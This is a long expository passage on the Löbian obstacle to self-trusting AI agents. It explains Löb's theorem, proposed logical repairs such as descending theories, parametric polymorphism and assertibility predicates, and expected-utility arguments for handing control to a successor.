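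By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if $\Box P$, then $P$", then T proves $P$. Here T is the formal system agent A reasons in, and $\Box P$ means that T proves $P$. Suppose A's goal is to keep a greenhouse warm, and let $P$ be the statement that switching off the heating on a freezing night keeps it warm. If T proves "if $\Box P$, then $P$" for this statement, then T proves that switching off the heating keeps the greenhouse warm. If T also proves that $P$ is false, T is inconsistent and proves every sentence, so A would have a proof in favour of any action.

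So if T is consistent, A can't approve B by this argument. Under Löb's theorem, T can still prove "if $\Box P$, then $P$" for any $P$ that T can already prove, but A needs this for actions it has not examined.

### How Löb's theorem works

The proof uses three facts about provability in a system such as PA:

- (a) If T proves $P$, then T proves $\Box P$. A proof is a finite list of symbols, and T can verify that such a list follows the rules.
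- (b) T proves that if $\Box(P \to Q)$ and $\Box P$, then $\Box Q$. One can join the two proofs and add one more line.
- (c) T proves that if $\Box P$, then $\Box\Box P$. This is fact (a) again, but now T itself proves it.

The proof also needs a sentence $L$ that means "if T proves this sentence, then $P$":

$$L \leftrightarrow (\Box L \to P).$$

Such a sentence exists for much the same reason that a program can use its own text. It resembles an old puzzle about the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". If we assume the sentence is true, we can conclude that Santa Claus exists. That proves the "if… then" claim, which is the sentence itself, so the sentence is true and Santa Claus exists. The puzzle arises because ordinary language lets a sentence refer to its own truth. Arithmetic can't do that, but it can express provability, and Löb's argument takes the same steps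 using provability instead of truth.

Suppose T proves $\Box P \to P$. Then T also proves each of these lines:

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $L \to (\Box L \to P)$ | meaning of $L$ |
| 2 | $\Box\big(L \to (\Box L \to P)\big)$ | line 1 and (a) |
| 3 | $\Box L \to \Box(\Box L \to P)$ | line 2 and (b) |
| 4 | $\Box L \to (\Box\Box L \to \Box P)$ | line 3 and (b) |
| 5 | $\Box L \to \Box\Box L$ | (c) |
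| 6 | $\Box L \to \Box P$ | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | $\Box L \to P$ | line 6 and the assumption $\Box P \to P$ |
| 8 | $L$ | line 7 and the meaning of $L$ |
| 9 | $\Box L$ | line 8 and (a) |
| 10 | $P$ | lines 7 and 9 |

The first six lines hold for any $P$, true or false. The proof first uses the assumption at line 7, and T proves $P$ three lines later.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which $P$ is "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means T is consistent. So if T proves its own consistency, T proves 0 = 1. A consistent system of this kind therefore can't prove its own consistency.

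Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's. Suppose T proves $\Box P \to P$ but doesn't prove $P$. Then adding "not $P$" to T as an axiom gives a consistent system. The new system proves that T doesn't prove $P$, which is equivalent to proving its own consistency, and Gödel's theorem rules that out.

So A can't avoid the problem by proving something weaker than soundness. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that A must at least prove that B's system is consistent, because an inconsistent system would let B prove that any action achieves the goal. But when B uses T, T can't prove even this.

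Most mathematicians are confident that PA is sound, and they can prove it in stronger systems, but an agent restricted to proofs in PA can't use that fact. This limitation is not evidence that T is unsound or that B is dangerous.

### A program that rejects its own copy

In the chocolate problem, the natural program X takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when PA proves that Y is a winner. X wins if PA is sound, but *Working through a small tiling result* shows why X rejects an exact copy of itself.

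Write $W(Y)$ for "Y is a winner", and let R be a program that refuses the chocolate. X accepts its copy only if PA proves $W(X)$, so suppose it does. Then PA also proves each of the following:

1. If X accepts R, then $W(R)$, because a winner accepts only winners.
2. X accepts R exactly when $\Box W(R)$, because this is X's rule.
3. If $\Box W(R)$, then $W(R)$, from the first two lines.
4. $W(R)$, by Löb's theorem.
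5. Not $W(R)$, because R refuses the chocolate.

The last two lines contradict each other. So if PA is consistent, it doesn't prove $W(X)$, and X rejects its copy.

Any sound check has to reject infinitely many winners. This argument shows that they include the program the agent has most reason to accept, and not only strange programs such as D, whose behaviour depends on whether some other program halts. The argument doesn't require R to come up as a candidate, only that X could be applied to R.

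If a special rule let X also accept exact copies of itself, X still couldn't accept a version with one variable renamed. X would need a proof that this version wins, and the five lines above rule out such a proof.

Another idea is to let X assume its own reliability. In *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, cousin_it considers a program X that accepts Y exactly when PA proves the sentence $Q$, "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". This X accepts its copy, since "if X is a winner, then X is a winner" is trivial, but it also accepts every other program. PA proves that if X is a winner and accepts Y, then Y is a winner. Since X accepts Y exactly when $\Box Q$, PA proves "if $\Box Q$, then $Q$". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves $Q$, whatever Y is. X therefore accepts programs that refuse the chocolate, so it is a loser.

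### What this means for the Gödel machine

The obstacle also arises for an agent that compares expected utilities instead of demanding certain success, as Fallenstein and Soares show in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Their agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted *suggester* that may propose another action. The agent takes the proposed action if the suggester supplies a valid proof in T that the action has at least as much expected utility as the default. Otherwise it takes the default.

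People can see why this design does no worse than the default: the agent either takes the default action or takes one that T proves is at least as good, and what T proves is true. But the agent can't use this argument to justify building another agent of the same kind, because it can't prove in T that whatever T proves is true. If it could, Löb's theorem would give it a proof that every possible action is at least as good as the new agent's default, so the new default would be the worst possible policy.

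A Gödel machine is nearly an agent of this kind, and by default it stays the same Gödel machine. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it can't justify a rewrite into another Gödel machine that uses the same axioms. They also argue that it has trouble proving any rewrite *strictly* better than carrying on, because it can't rule out that its own axioms are inconsistent. If they are, it might later "prove" a target theorem about any program at all, and that program might happen to be the best one possible. Carrying on could then be at least as good as the rewrite.

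This second argument doesn't apply to every rewrite. Schmidhuber describes a machine that starts with a long set-up phase in which it earns nothing, although it could earn the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever. If the machine installs a lever-pressing program now, it earns the maximum from then on. If it waits, it loses reward that no later rewrite can make up, because none can earn more than the maximum. The machine can therefore compare the two choices without knowing whether its later proofs will be reliable.

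Schmidhuber's other example is less convincing. He suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the few resources the change requires. But a faster searcher is useful only if the rewrites it finds are good. If the axioms are unsound, a faster searcher may just reach a disastrous rewrite sooner. To rule this out by a general argument, the machine again has to prove that its own proofs are reliable.

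### Is the difficulty artificial?

People who verify software rarely run into Löb's theorem. They prove, for instance, that a counter goes down by one on each pass through a loop and that the loop stops when the counter reaches zero. Such a proof is about the program and doesn't mention provability. An agent can verify a new sorting routine or chess planner in the same way.

This objection holds for most changes an agent would want to make. The obstacle arises only when the successor will act on proofs in a system at least as strong as the agent's own, and the agent must show that those actions will turn out well. It never arises with a fixed approval routine, because the designers have already judged the routine's logic sound.

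The question comes up again when the agent considers replacing the routine. Some replacements are still easy to verify. If a new, faster proof checker accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one, the agent can show this by comparing the two programs, without asking whether the proofs are reliable. Showing this is enough if the agent only requires that every future planner come with a proof in T.

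A new routine is hardest to verify when it uses an axiom that T lacks. It accepts proofs that the old one rejects, so the agent can't show that the two are equivalent. Instead, it has to show that planners accepted because of the new axiom will be safe. A general argument would have to cover everything the new system proves, which includes everything T proves, and T can't prove even its own theorems trustworthy. The agent therefore needs some reason other than a proof in T to adopt the axiom. *Paradoxes of rational agency* mentions restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite, which avoids the difficulty by ruling out the replacement.

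How much this obstacle matters depends on how often a self-improving agent would need a new logic. Nobody has built an agent that stopped improving because it lacked one, so there is no direct evidence that the obstacle matters in practice. The argument that it does rests on Fallenstein's expectation that later agents will outgrow the design principles of the first ones.

Others doubt that a sensible agent would want to prove its own soundness. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) recommends agents that are confident of particular beliefs for which they have good reasons, but have no general confidence that whatever they believe is true. The agents it models don't always know whether they know something, and Löb's theorem can't be derived in their logic. This doesn't help agent A, though it may describe people well. A's "beliefs" are the theorems of T, and facts (a) to (c) hold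 for those theorems whether or not A has general confidence in them. Without that confidence, A also lacks the general claim about B that it was looking for.

*Provability of Consistency* (2026) goes further and denies any logical barrier to self-verification. It argues that the sentence Gödel's theorem shows PA cannot prove is stronger than consistency requires. PA can verify its own consistency in a different sense, using a procedure that takes any derivation and supplies a proof in PA that the derivation doesn't end in a contradiction.

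Even if this is the better definition of consistency, it doesn't make A's argument work. A needs to conclude that *no* action B takes will fail, but it would know only that, for each derivation, there is a proof that the derivation is harmless. To reach that conclusion, A has to infer that what these proofs establish is true, which is the step that was missing before. The idea may be more useful for an agent that demands something different of its successors, and some of the proposed repairs take this approach.

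Real agents can only consider proofs up to a certain length, and for any fixed limit, PA does prove that a sentence with a proof within that limit is true. One way to prove this is to check every string within the limit. Either one of the strings proves the sentence, or none does and there is no proof to trust. But with 50 characters to choose from, there are about $10^{1699}$ strings of 1,000 characters, so the agent could never use a proof of this kind.

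A single general argument for all limits would avoid the enumeration, but a bounded version of Löb's theorem applies to it, which *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) takes from Critch (2019). Let $\varphi[k]$ be a claim that mentions a number $k$. If the system can prove, for all large $k$, that $\varphi[k]$ is true whenever it has a proof of length at most $k$, then the system proves $\varphi[k]$ for all large $k$. An agent that used such an argument to trust its successor's short proofs would again end up with proofs of false claims. Exactly how large $k$ must be is unclear. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem the closely related question of how long the shortest proof of $P$ can be, given a proof of "if $\Box P$, then $P$" with $k$ symbols.

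One could still object that the difficulty is an artifact of formal proof. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* cites a critique by Sunehag and Hutter, who consider logical reasoning far less efficient than probabilistic methods for real-world systems. It adds that any proof about a goal in the world depends on assumed prior probabilities. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) accordingly replace the proof for each rewrite with a statistical test. Fallenstein and Soares agree that logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment, but they consider it a natural tool for reasoning about source code. They expect agents that need very high confidence in a successor to use something like logic.

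They also give an example that doesn't involve formal proofs. An agent wants a button to be pressed at some point, and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing it will face the same choice at the next step with the same code. It reasons: "Suppose I don't press the button now. At the next step, either I will press it, or I will have found a good argument that it will be pressed later anyway. Either way it gets pressed, so I needn't press it now." The agent reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button.

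Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*. The agent goes wrong because it relies on its future self's reasoning, which relies on the reasoning of a still later self, and so on forever. A proof-based agent would make the same mistake if its system could prove its own soundness. An agent using a standard system such as ZFC, the usual axioms for set theory, can't prove that its future arguments will be correct, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button. Any repair that gives agents more confidence in their successors must avoid reintroducing the paradox.

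## Logical repairs and what they cost

Löb's theorem stops agent A from approving a successor that acts on proofs in A's own formal system. The most direct workaround is to give the successor a weaker system.

### Weaker and weaker theories

Let $T_0$ be ZFC. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus axioms stating that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, and let $T_2$ be $T_1$ plus axioms stating the same about $T_1$. None of these theories has an axiom about its own proofs, so Löb's theorem causes no trouble. Fallenstein and Soares, who take this construction from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, note that all the theories are consistent if a certain very large infinite set exists. Mathematicians usually make the same assumption to prove ZFC consistent.

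Suppose three agents look after the greenhouse in turn, and each acts only on a proof that its action keeps the greenhouse warm.

| Agent | Theory | Can it approve a successor that acts on its own proofs? |
|---|---|---|
| A | $T_2$ | Yes, if the successor uses $T_1$, because $T_2$ has axioms stating that $T_1$'s theorems are true |
| B | $T_1$ | Yes, if the successor uses $T_0$, for the same reason |
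| C | $T_0$ | No, because $T_0$ has no such axioms |

A can approve B without knowing that B will build C. Building C is one of B's actions, so B will do it only if B has a proof in $T_1$ that building C keeps the greenhouse warm, and A already accepts everything that $T_1$ proves.

The chain ends with C, which can still install a faster sorting routine but can't hand over to another agent of its own kind. An agent that starts with $T_7$ can make seven such handovers, and starting higher only postpones the end. The forum post *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* describes the last program in a chain like this as having "run out of math to believe in". Each successor also can't prove everything its parent could, whereas a more capable successor would normally need at least as much mathematics as its parent.

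### The button that nobody presses

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found an infinite sequence of theories $U_0, U_1, U_2, \dots$, which successive agents use in order. Each theory proves that the next one is sound, so every agent in an endless chain can approve its successor. Löb's theorem doesn't apply because no theory in the sequence proves itself sound. However, the theories are unsound, though consistent.

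The procrastination paradox, now with a chain of agents, explains why. Agent $i$ uses $U_i$ and has a sensible-looking rule: press the button now, unless $U_i$ proves that a later agent will press it. Then $U_i$ proves each of the following:

1. If agent $i+1$ doesn't press the button, then $U_{i+1}$ proves that a later agent will, because this is agent $i+1$'s rule.
2. Whatever $U_{i+1}$ proves is true.
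3. So either agent $i+1$ presses the button or a later agent does.

Agent $i$ now has the proof it was looking for, so it does not press the button. The same holds for every $i$, so no agent ever presses it. Each agent has followed its rule and has a formally correct proof that the goal will be achieved, but the goal is not achieved. An acceptance test can therefore solve the problem of self-trust in theory and still approve a chain of agents that never achieves its goal.

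Other sequences fail in the same way. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong: if every theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves the next one sound, the theories can have only *nonstandard models*. This means that their axioms can be true only of number systems that contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. In the button example, $U_0$ proves that someone presses the button at some step. But for any particular step, running the agent's proof search shows that the agent doesn't press the button then, so the step at which someone presses it would have to be one of the extra numbers.

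Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't automatically help. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a probabilistic system to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but Fallenstein and Soares note that it turned out to have almost the same problem.

### Goals that can only fail visibly

One can repair the sequence by asking each theory to prove less about the next. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, numbers all strings of symbols and defines

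$$V_n = \text{PA} + \big(\text{string } n \text{ is not a ZFC proof of } 0=1 \;\to\; V_{n+1} \text{ is consistent}\big).$$

If ZFC is consistent, PA can prove for any particular $n$ that string $n$ isn't such a proof, so $V_n$ proves that $V_{n+1}$ is consistent. But PA can't prove that *no* string is such a proof, so it can't prove that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent. If it could, $V_0$ would be inconsistent by a Löbian argument.

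Fallenstein shows that $V_0$ is consistent if ZFC is, by the following argument:

1. Suppose ZFC were inconsistent, and let string $n$ be the first ZFC proof of a contradiction. The extra axiom of $V_n$ is then empty, so $V_n$ is just PA. $V_{n-1}$ is PA plus the claim that PA is consistent, and so on back to $V_0$. ZFC proves that all of these theories are consistent.
2. ZFC can carry out step 1 itself, so it proves "if $V_0$ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".
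3. If $V_0$ really were inconsistent, ZFC could verify this and would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC would be inconsistent.

The later theories are consistent too, because an inconsistency in any of them would make the one before it inconsistent. So the extra axioms are all true, and the theories $V_n$, unlike the $U_i$, are sound.

Consistency is enough for certain goals. Suppose an agent whose goal is that the world is never destroyed uses $V_{n+1}$ to prove that some action is safe. If the action weren't safe, the world would end at some definite time, and $V_{n+1}$ could prove this by calculating what happens up to then, which would contradict its proof that the action is safe. Since $V_n$ proves that $V_{n+1}$ is consistent, the parent can conclude that the action is safe. The calculation has to be possible in principle, so the world must be computable.

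This argument doesn't work for the button. If nobody ever presses it, no finite calculation can show this, because someone might still press it later. An agent that uses $V_n$ can't justify leaving the button to its successor, so it presses the button itself. The repair avoids the procrastination paradox, but it doesn't let an agent trust its successor with any goal that must be achieved at some unspecified time.

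The loss is smaller than it looks, because Fallenstein and Soares can extend the method to discounted utility. In the chess example with $\gamma = 0.9$, suppose a successor claims that its action is at least as good as the default, although the action earns 0.59 a step and the default earns 0.6. After 44 steps, the default has accumulated 5.942, while the action's total can't exceed 5.940 even if every later step earns the maximum. This finite calculation refutes the claim, so a parent that knows its successor's theory is consistent can rely on such claims. The method requires computable rational utilities and discount factors, and distant losses again hardly count.

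Unlike the three greenhouse agents, agents that use the $V_n$ don't keep getting weaker. Each theory proves everything that the next one does, so strength can only stay the same or fall. Fallenstein measures strength by *proof-theoretic ordinals*, a standard scale on which no sequence of values can keep falling forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same strength.

### An unspecified number of trust levels

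Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe a construction they call *parametric polymorphism*, in which every agent uses the same theory. Its proofs are meant to hold however many levels of trust remain.

In a simple version, the theory $T_\kappa$ consists of PA, a new symbol $\kappa$ for some whole number, and an axiom for each statement $\varphi$ that may mention $\kappa$:

$$\text{if } \kappa > 0 \text{ and } T_\kappa \text{ proves } \varphi(\kappa), \text{ then } \varphi(\kappa - 1).$$

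For the chocolate problem, we also need a notion from *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*. Call a program *safe for $n$ steps* if no chain of at most $n$ handovers leads from it to a program that refuses the chocolate. Let X take the chocolate and accept Y exactly when $T_\kappa$ proves that Y is safe for $\kappa$ steps. X accepts its own copy, because $T_\kappa$ can reason as follows:

1. X takes the chocolate, so X is safe for 0 steps. This settles the case $\kappa = 0$.
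2. Suppose $\kappa > 0$ and X accepts Y. Then $T_\kappa$ proves that Y is safe for $\kappa$ steps.
3. By the new axiom, Y is safe for $\kappa - 1$ steps.
4. This holds for every Y that X accepts, so X is safe for $\kappa$ steps.

Löb's theorem would apply only if the theory could infer $\varphi(\kappa)$ from "$T_\kappa$ proves $\varphi(\kappa)$". The axiom gives only $\varphi(\kappa-1)$, which is enough because a handover lowers $\kappa$ by one anyway.

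X is also right to accept the programs it accepts. The new axioms are trivially true for $\kappa = 0$. If they are true for $\kappa = n$, then everything $T_\kappa$ proves is true for $\kappa = n$, which is what the axioms claim for $\kappa = n+1$. So they are true for every whole number $\kappa$. Any program X accepts is therefore safe for any number of steps, which makes it a winner.

According to a reply in the discussion of *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, an agent far along the chain cannot discover that $\kappa$ was too small, because it never discovers anything about $\kappa$. Every value of $\kappa$ is compatible with the axioms, so $T_\kappa$ can neither prove nor refute "$\kappa > 5$".

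The same ignorance limits the method. Suppose the goal is to get the button pressed some day, and the successor acts on proofs of "if $\kappa > 0$, someone presses the button". The parent can infer only "if $\kappa > 1$, someone presses the button", so it must accept a weaker guarantee than its successor. The grandparent must accept "if $\kappa > 2$", and the chain is again finite. X avoided this because safety, unlike getting the button pressed "some day", can be stated for exactly $\kappa$ steps.

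The name comes from programming languages, but the idea differs from the parametricity of the planner that could only compare scores. That planner had to work for every *type* of score, while a proof here has to work for every *number* $\kappa$. The guarantee here comes from extra axioms in a logical theory, not from typing rules. Researchers have implemented a related device, model polymorphism, in a proof assistant.

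### Accepting something less than truth

The mathematician Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* starts with an easier case, in which an agent acts and its assistant only proves theorems. The assistant reports that it has proved $P$ in T, where $P$ would justify some action. The agent then knows that T proves $P$, but it can't conclude $P$ without checking the proof line by line.

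Letting the agent act on "T proves $P$" as if it were $P$ is not a sufficient repair. The agent might prove "either $P$ is true or T proves $P$" without being able to prove either half. Or it might prove that, for every number $n$, T proves $P(n)$, but be unable to prove $P(n)$ for all $n$.

Weaver adds a predicate for *assertibility*, written $\text{Ass}(P)$ here, which means that $P$ has a perfect rational justification. Its axioms include:

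- if $P$, then $\text{Ass}(P)$;
- if $\text{Ass}(P \to Q)$ and $\text{Ass}(P)$, then $\text{Ass}(Q)$;
- if $\text{Ass}(P(n))$ for every $n$, then $\text{Ass}(\text{for every } n,\ P(n))$.

He leaves out the converse of the first axiom, "if $\text{Ass}(P)$, then $P$". He also doesn't assume that a statement about assertibility must be either true or false. With either assumption, a sentence that denies its own assertibility would cause trouble.

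The extended system proves that all its own theorems are assertible by proving that its axioms are assertible and that its rules of inference preserve assertibility. The agent then follows one new rule, that $\text{Ass}(P)$ justifies any action $P$ would justify. When the assistant reports a proof of $P$, the agent concludes $\text{Ass}(P)$ and acts. It can also act on "either $P$ is true or T proves $P$", because each half implies $\text{Ass}(P)$. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the system never proves "if T proves $P$, then $P$".

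The agent therefore acts on statements that it can't show to be true. Weaver proves that this is safe for statements of arithmetic if the original system is sound, since the extended system then never proves $\text{Ass}(P)$ for a false $P$. Consistency isn't enough, because PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is a consistent system, but its extension proves $\text{Ass}(0=1)$. People still have to judge the original system sound, and they build that judgement into the agent's rule for acting.

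None of this covers a successor that acts on its own. Weaver's suggestion of restricting which code a machine may rewrite prevents the successor from acting. The machine could replace its theorem prover any number of times, but not the part that decides when a theorem justifies an action. That part has the same drawback as the fixed approval routine.

Weaver also gives a construction for successors that do act. Agent $i$ may act if it proves that its action makes the goal assertible to degree $\kappa_i$, meaning that one applies $\text{Ass}$ to the goal $\kappa_i$ times. The numbers satisfy

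$$\kappa_1 = \kappa_2 + 1, \quad \kappa_2 = \kappa_3 + 1, \quad \kappa_3 = \kappa_4 + 1, \;\dots$$

When agent 1 considers activating agent 2, it knows that agent 2 will have a proof of degree $\kappa_2$. The existence of that proof adds one more $\text{Ass}$, so agent 1 reaches degree $\kappa_2 + 1$, which equals the $\kappa_1$ it needs. All the agents use the same formal system, and the chain of agents never ends.

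But no ordinary whole numbers satisfy all these equations, because $\kappa_1$ would have to be larger than every whole number. The system is consistent only because any single proof uses finitely many of the equations. Weaver calls the construction nonstandard and doubts that any standard solution exists unless one changes the problem. The construction also doesn't prevent procrastination, because each agent only has to show that its successor will do something, and activating yet another agent counts.

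### Requiring a proof at each handover

Payor's repair, in *Working through a small tiling result*, changes the property that the agent has to prove. In the original chocolate problem, X had to prove in advance that every chain of successors would always take the chocolate. Payor asks only that each accepted successor be *provably* good:

$$g(X) \;\leftrightarrow\; X \text{ takes the chocolate} \;\wedge\; \forall Y\,\big(X \text{ accepts } Y \to \Box g(Y)\big).$$

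The definition refers to itself, but only inside $\Box$, where it mentions its own text. Arithmetic allows this, as it did for the sentence $L$ in the proof of Löb's theorem. Löb's theorem also shows that all properties satisfying the definition are provably equivalent. A commenter had worried that agents using different such properties wouldn't trust each other, but withdrew the objection because of this result.

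Now let B be the program that takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when $\Box g(Y)$. Putting B into the definition gives

$$g(B) \;\leftrightarrow\; \text{true} \;\wedge\; \forall Y\,\big(\Box g(Y) \to \Box g(Y)\big).$$

The right-hand side is trivially true, so T proves $g(B)$, and B accepts its own copy. It also accepts a version of itself with a variable renamed, and everything the original program accepted. Payor credits the idea to a forum user called Giles, who proposed it thirteen years earlier.

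The original program failed because it had to infer "Y is a winner" from "T proves that Y is a winner". B doesn't need this kind of inference, but people who believe that T is sound can make it when reasoning about B. If $\Box g(Y)$, then $g(Y)$, so Y takes the chocolate and accepts only programs that are provably good, and the same reasoning applies to every later successor. B can prove that it takes the chocolate, and that for each successor there will be a proof that the successor takes it. For the successor's successor, it can prove only that there will be a proof that there is a proof. Each further successor adds another layer of provability, and B can't conclude from these results that it is a winner.

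Payor gives an example of a program that B still rejects. Let Z take the chocolate and accept Y when T proves that a proof of $g(Y)$ exists, that is, when $\Box\Box g(Y)$. To accept Z, B would need a proof that

$$\Box\Box g(Y) \to \Box g(Y) \quad\text{for every } Y.$$

Let Y be R, the program that refuses the chocolate. T proves that $g(R)$ is false, so a proof of $g(R)$ would make T inconsistent. The formula above then amounts to "if T proves that T is inconsistent, then T is inconsistent". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it proves its own inconsistency, which a sound system doesn't do. So B rejects Z, even though Z accepts exactly the same programs as B if T is sound.

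Payor thinks that the repair adapts to any standard setting of the problem, while calling it brittle. The button is a counterexample to at least the most obvious adaptation. Call a program good if it presses the button now or hands over to a program that is provably good:

$$h(X) \;\leftrightarrow\; X \text{ presses the button} \;\vee\; \exists Y\,\big(X \text{ hands over to } Y \wedge \Box h(Y)\big).$$

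Let N be a program that never presses the button and always hands over to a copy of itself. Then T proves $h(N) \leftrightarrow \Box h(N)$. In particular, T proves $\Box h(N) \rightarrow h(N)$, so by Löb's theorem it proves $h(N)$. N therefore passes the test with a valid proof in a sound system, even though neither N nor any of its copies ever presses the button. This danger doesn't show up in the chocolate problem because every program in the chain has to take the chocolate immediately.

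### Not losing sooner than the parent

In *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, cousin_it had earlier proposed to compare the successor with the agent itself. A program loses in one step if it refuses the chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses, and so on. Write $S_n(X)$ for "X can't lose within $n$ steps". The program X takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when PA proves that

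$$\text{for every } n, \text{ if } S_n(X) \text{ then } S_n(Y).$$

X accepts its own copy, because the condition is trivial in that case. X is also a winner if PA is sound. It can't lose in one step, because it takes the chocolate. Therefore no Y that it accepts can lose in one step, so X can't lose in two. Then no such Y can lose in two steps, so X can't lose in three.

This rule resembles the failed one, which accepted Y if PA proved "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner" and so accepted everything. This rule, however, counts steps. If X can't lose within $n+1$ steps, then a program it accepts can't lose within $n$. Applying Löb's theorem would require that program to be safe for $n+1$ steps too. In the failed rule, "winner" covered all values of $n$ at once, so the one-step difference disappeared and Löb's theorem applied.

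We can show that X accepts every program that Payor's B accepts. Let $C$ be the claim that every program with the property $g$ meets cousin_it's condition. PA can prove "if $\Box C$, then $C$" as follows:

1. Suppose $\Box C$, and take any Y with $g(Y)$. Y takes the chocolate, so it can't lose in one step.
2. If Y accepts some program W, then $\Box g(W)$. Together with $\Box C$, this means that PA proves that W meets cousin_it's condition, so X accepts W.
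3. If X can't lose within $n+1$ steps, then W can't lose within $n$. This is true of every W that Y accepts, so Y can't lose within $n+1$ steps either.

PA proves $C$ by Löb's theorem, so whenever PA proves $g(Y)$, it also proves that Y meets cousin_it's condition. Löb's theorem, which caused the original obstacle, helps an agent trust more programs here.

X even accepts Z, the variant that B rejects. Suppose that X can't lose within $n+1$ steps, where $n$ is at least 1, and that Z accepts Y, so $\Box\Box g(Y)$ holds. Consider a helper program that accepts no successors and takes the chocolate exactly when $\Box g(Y)$ holds. It can check this because programs in cousin_it's problem may consult a provability oracle. PA proves $\Box g(Y)$, so it proves that the helper is a winner, and X accepts the helper. Since X can't lose in two steps, the helper does take the chocolate, so $\Box g(Y)$ holds.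 X therefore accepts Y, so Y can't lose within $n$ steps, and Z can't lose within $n+1$. The assumption that X can't lose within $n+1$ steps justifies relying on PA's proofs here, and that justification was missing for B.

The drawback of this generality is that acceptance is only relative. A proof that Y can't lose sooner than X is useless if X is a loser, so people still need to know that PA is sound before they run X. The rule also fails for the button, because a program that never presses it can't be said to have lost after any finite number of steps and so meets the condition.

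Wei Dai suggested a stricter rule, which cousin_it reports in the same discussion. X accepts Y if PA proves that Y takes the chocolate and accepts only programs that X would also accept. This rule is easier to understand, but a successor can never accept a program that its parent would reject, even if the successor has found a better test.

### Trusting only short proofs

Payor suspects that all these difficulties come from using one proof of fixed length to justify trusting proofs of every length. Löb's theorem starts from such a proof, namely a proof of "if $\Box P$, then $P$". Suppose instead that an agent trusts only proofs with at most $k$ symbols, and uses a longer proof to justify this. Payor believes that Löb's theorem no longer works if there is a separate, longer proof for each limit $k$, but admits to having no clear explanation.

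Such limited trust would let B accept a version of Z. Let $Z_k$ accept Y only if a proof of at most $k$ symbols shows that $g(Y)$ has a proof of at most $k$ symbols. T can in principle establish by enumeration that all proofs this short have true conclusions, so T proves $g(Z_k)$, and B accepts $Z_k$.

The enumeration is still hopeless in practice, and the bounded version of Löb's theorem is still an obstacle to a single short argument for all limits. The chain of successors may also end, as it did with the weaker and weaker theories. If an agent must always use longer proofs than the ones it trusts, its successor has to work with a lower limit, and the size of each reduction determines how soon the chain ends. An agent that can handle proofs of a million symbols could make hundreds of thousands of handovers if each one lowered the limit by one symbol, but if each one divided the limit by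 ten, the sixth successor could use only proofs of one symbol.

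## Trusting a successor by expected utility

An agent that acts on probabilities can hand control to a successor it hasn't proved sound, even one that will sometimes be wrong, as long as it believes that doing so has a higher expected utility than keeping control.

Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this. Its proof needs "if $\Box P$, then $P$" to be a theorem of T, and an agent that is only 99.9 per cent sure of this conditional has not proved it in T. Demski and colleagues credit the observation to Stuart Armstrong, who made it in 2013 but did not show that any agent would trust its successor. Fallenstein and Soares's agent also compared expected utilities, but it still faced the obstacle because it required a proof of each comparison.

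### When handing over is worth it

Suppose the greenhouse agent has to decide each evening whether to heat. Heating has a utility of 8 whatever the weather, because the plants survive but the fuel costs money. Not heating has a utility of 10 on a mild night and 0 in a frost. The agent thinks the probability of frost is 0.3, so not heating has an expected utility of 7. This is less than 8, so the agent heats.

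A proposed successor has a forecast that is right 90 per cent of the time, in frost and mild weather alike. It will predict frost with probability 0.34 and mild weather with probability 0.66. After a prediction of mild weather, the chance of frost is only 4.5 per cent, so a successor with the agent's goal turns the heating off. After a prediction of frost, it heats. A successor with another goal would use the forecast differently:

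| Who decides | What it does | Expected utility for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Always heats | 8 |
| Successor with the same goal | Heats if the forecast is frost | 9.02 |
| Successor that only wants to save fuel | Never heats | 7 |
| Successor that wants the plants to die | Heats if the forecast is mild | 5.98 |

The agent should hand over control if it is sure the successor shares its goal. If the successor might only want to save fuel, the agent should still hand over unless the probability of this is above about 50 per cent. If the successor might want the plants to die, the limit is about 34 per cent. A forecast that is right 99 per cent of the time would raise the second figure in the table to 9.36 but lower the last to 5.64, so better information makes a hostile successor more harmful.

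The limit falls much further if the successor controls more than the heating. If a successor with the wrong goal could do damage worth −100, the agent should refuse whenever the probability of a wrong goal exceeds 1 per cent.

### What the agent has to believe

In this example, the agent could work out what the successor would do given each forecast. But a more capable successor will use evidence and arguments that the agent can't list in advance, so the agent needs a general reason to prefer the successor's judgement.

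Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, examine what such a reason could be. The traditional answer is a principle called Reflection. If $\pi$ is the agent's probability function and $P$ is the expert's, whatever that turns out to be, then

$$\pi(\,\cdot \mid P = \rho) = \rho.$$

So if the greenhouse agent learned only that its successor gave frost a probability of 4.5 per cent, it would adopt that figure itself.

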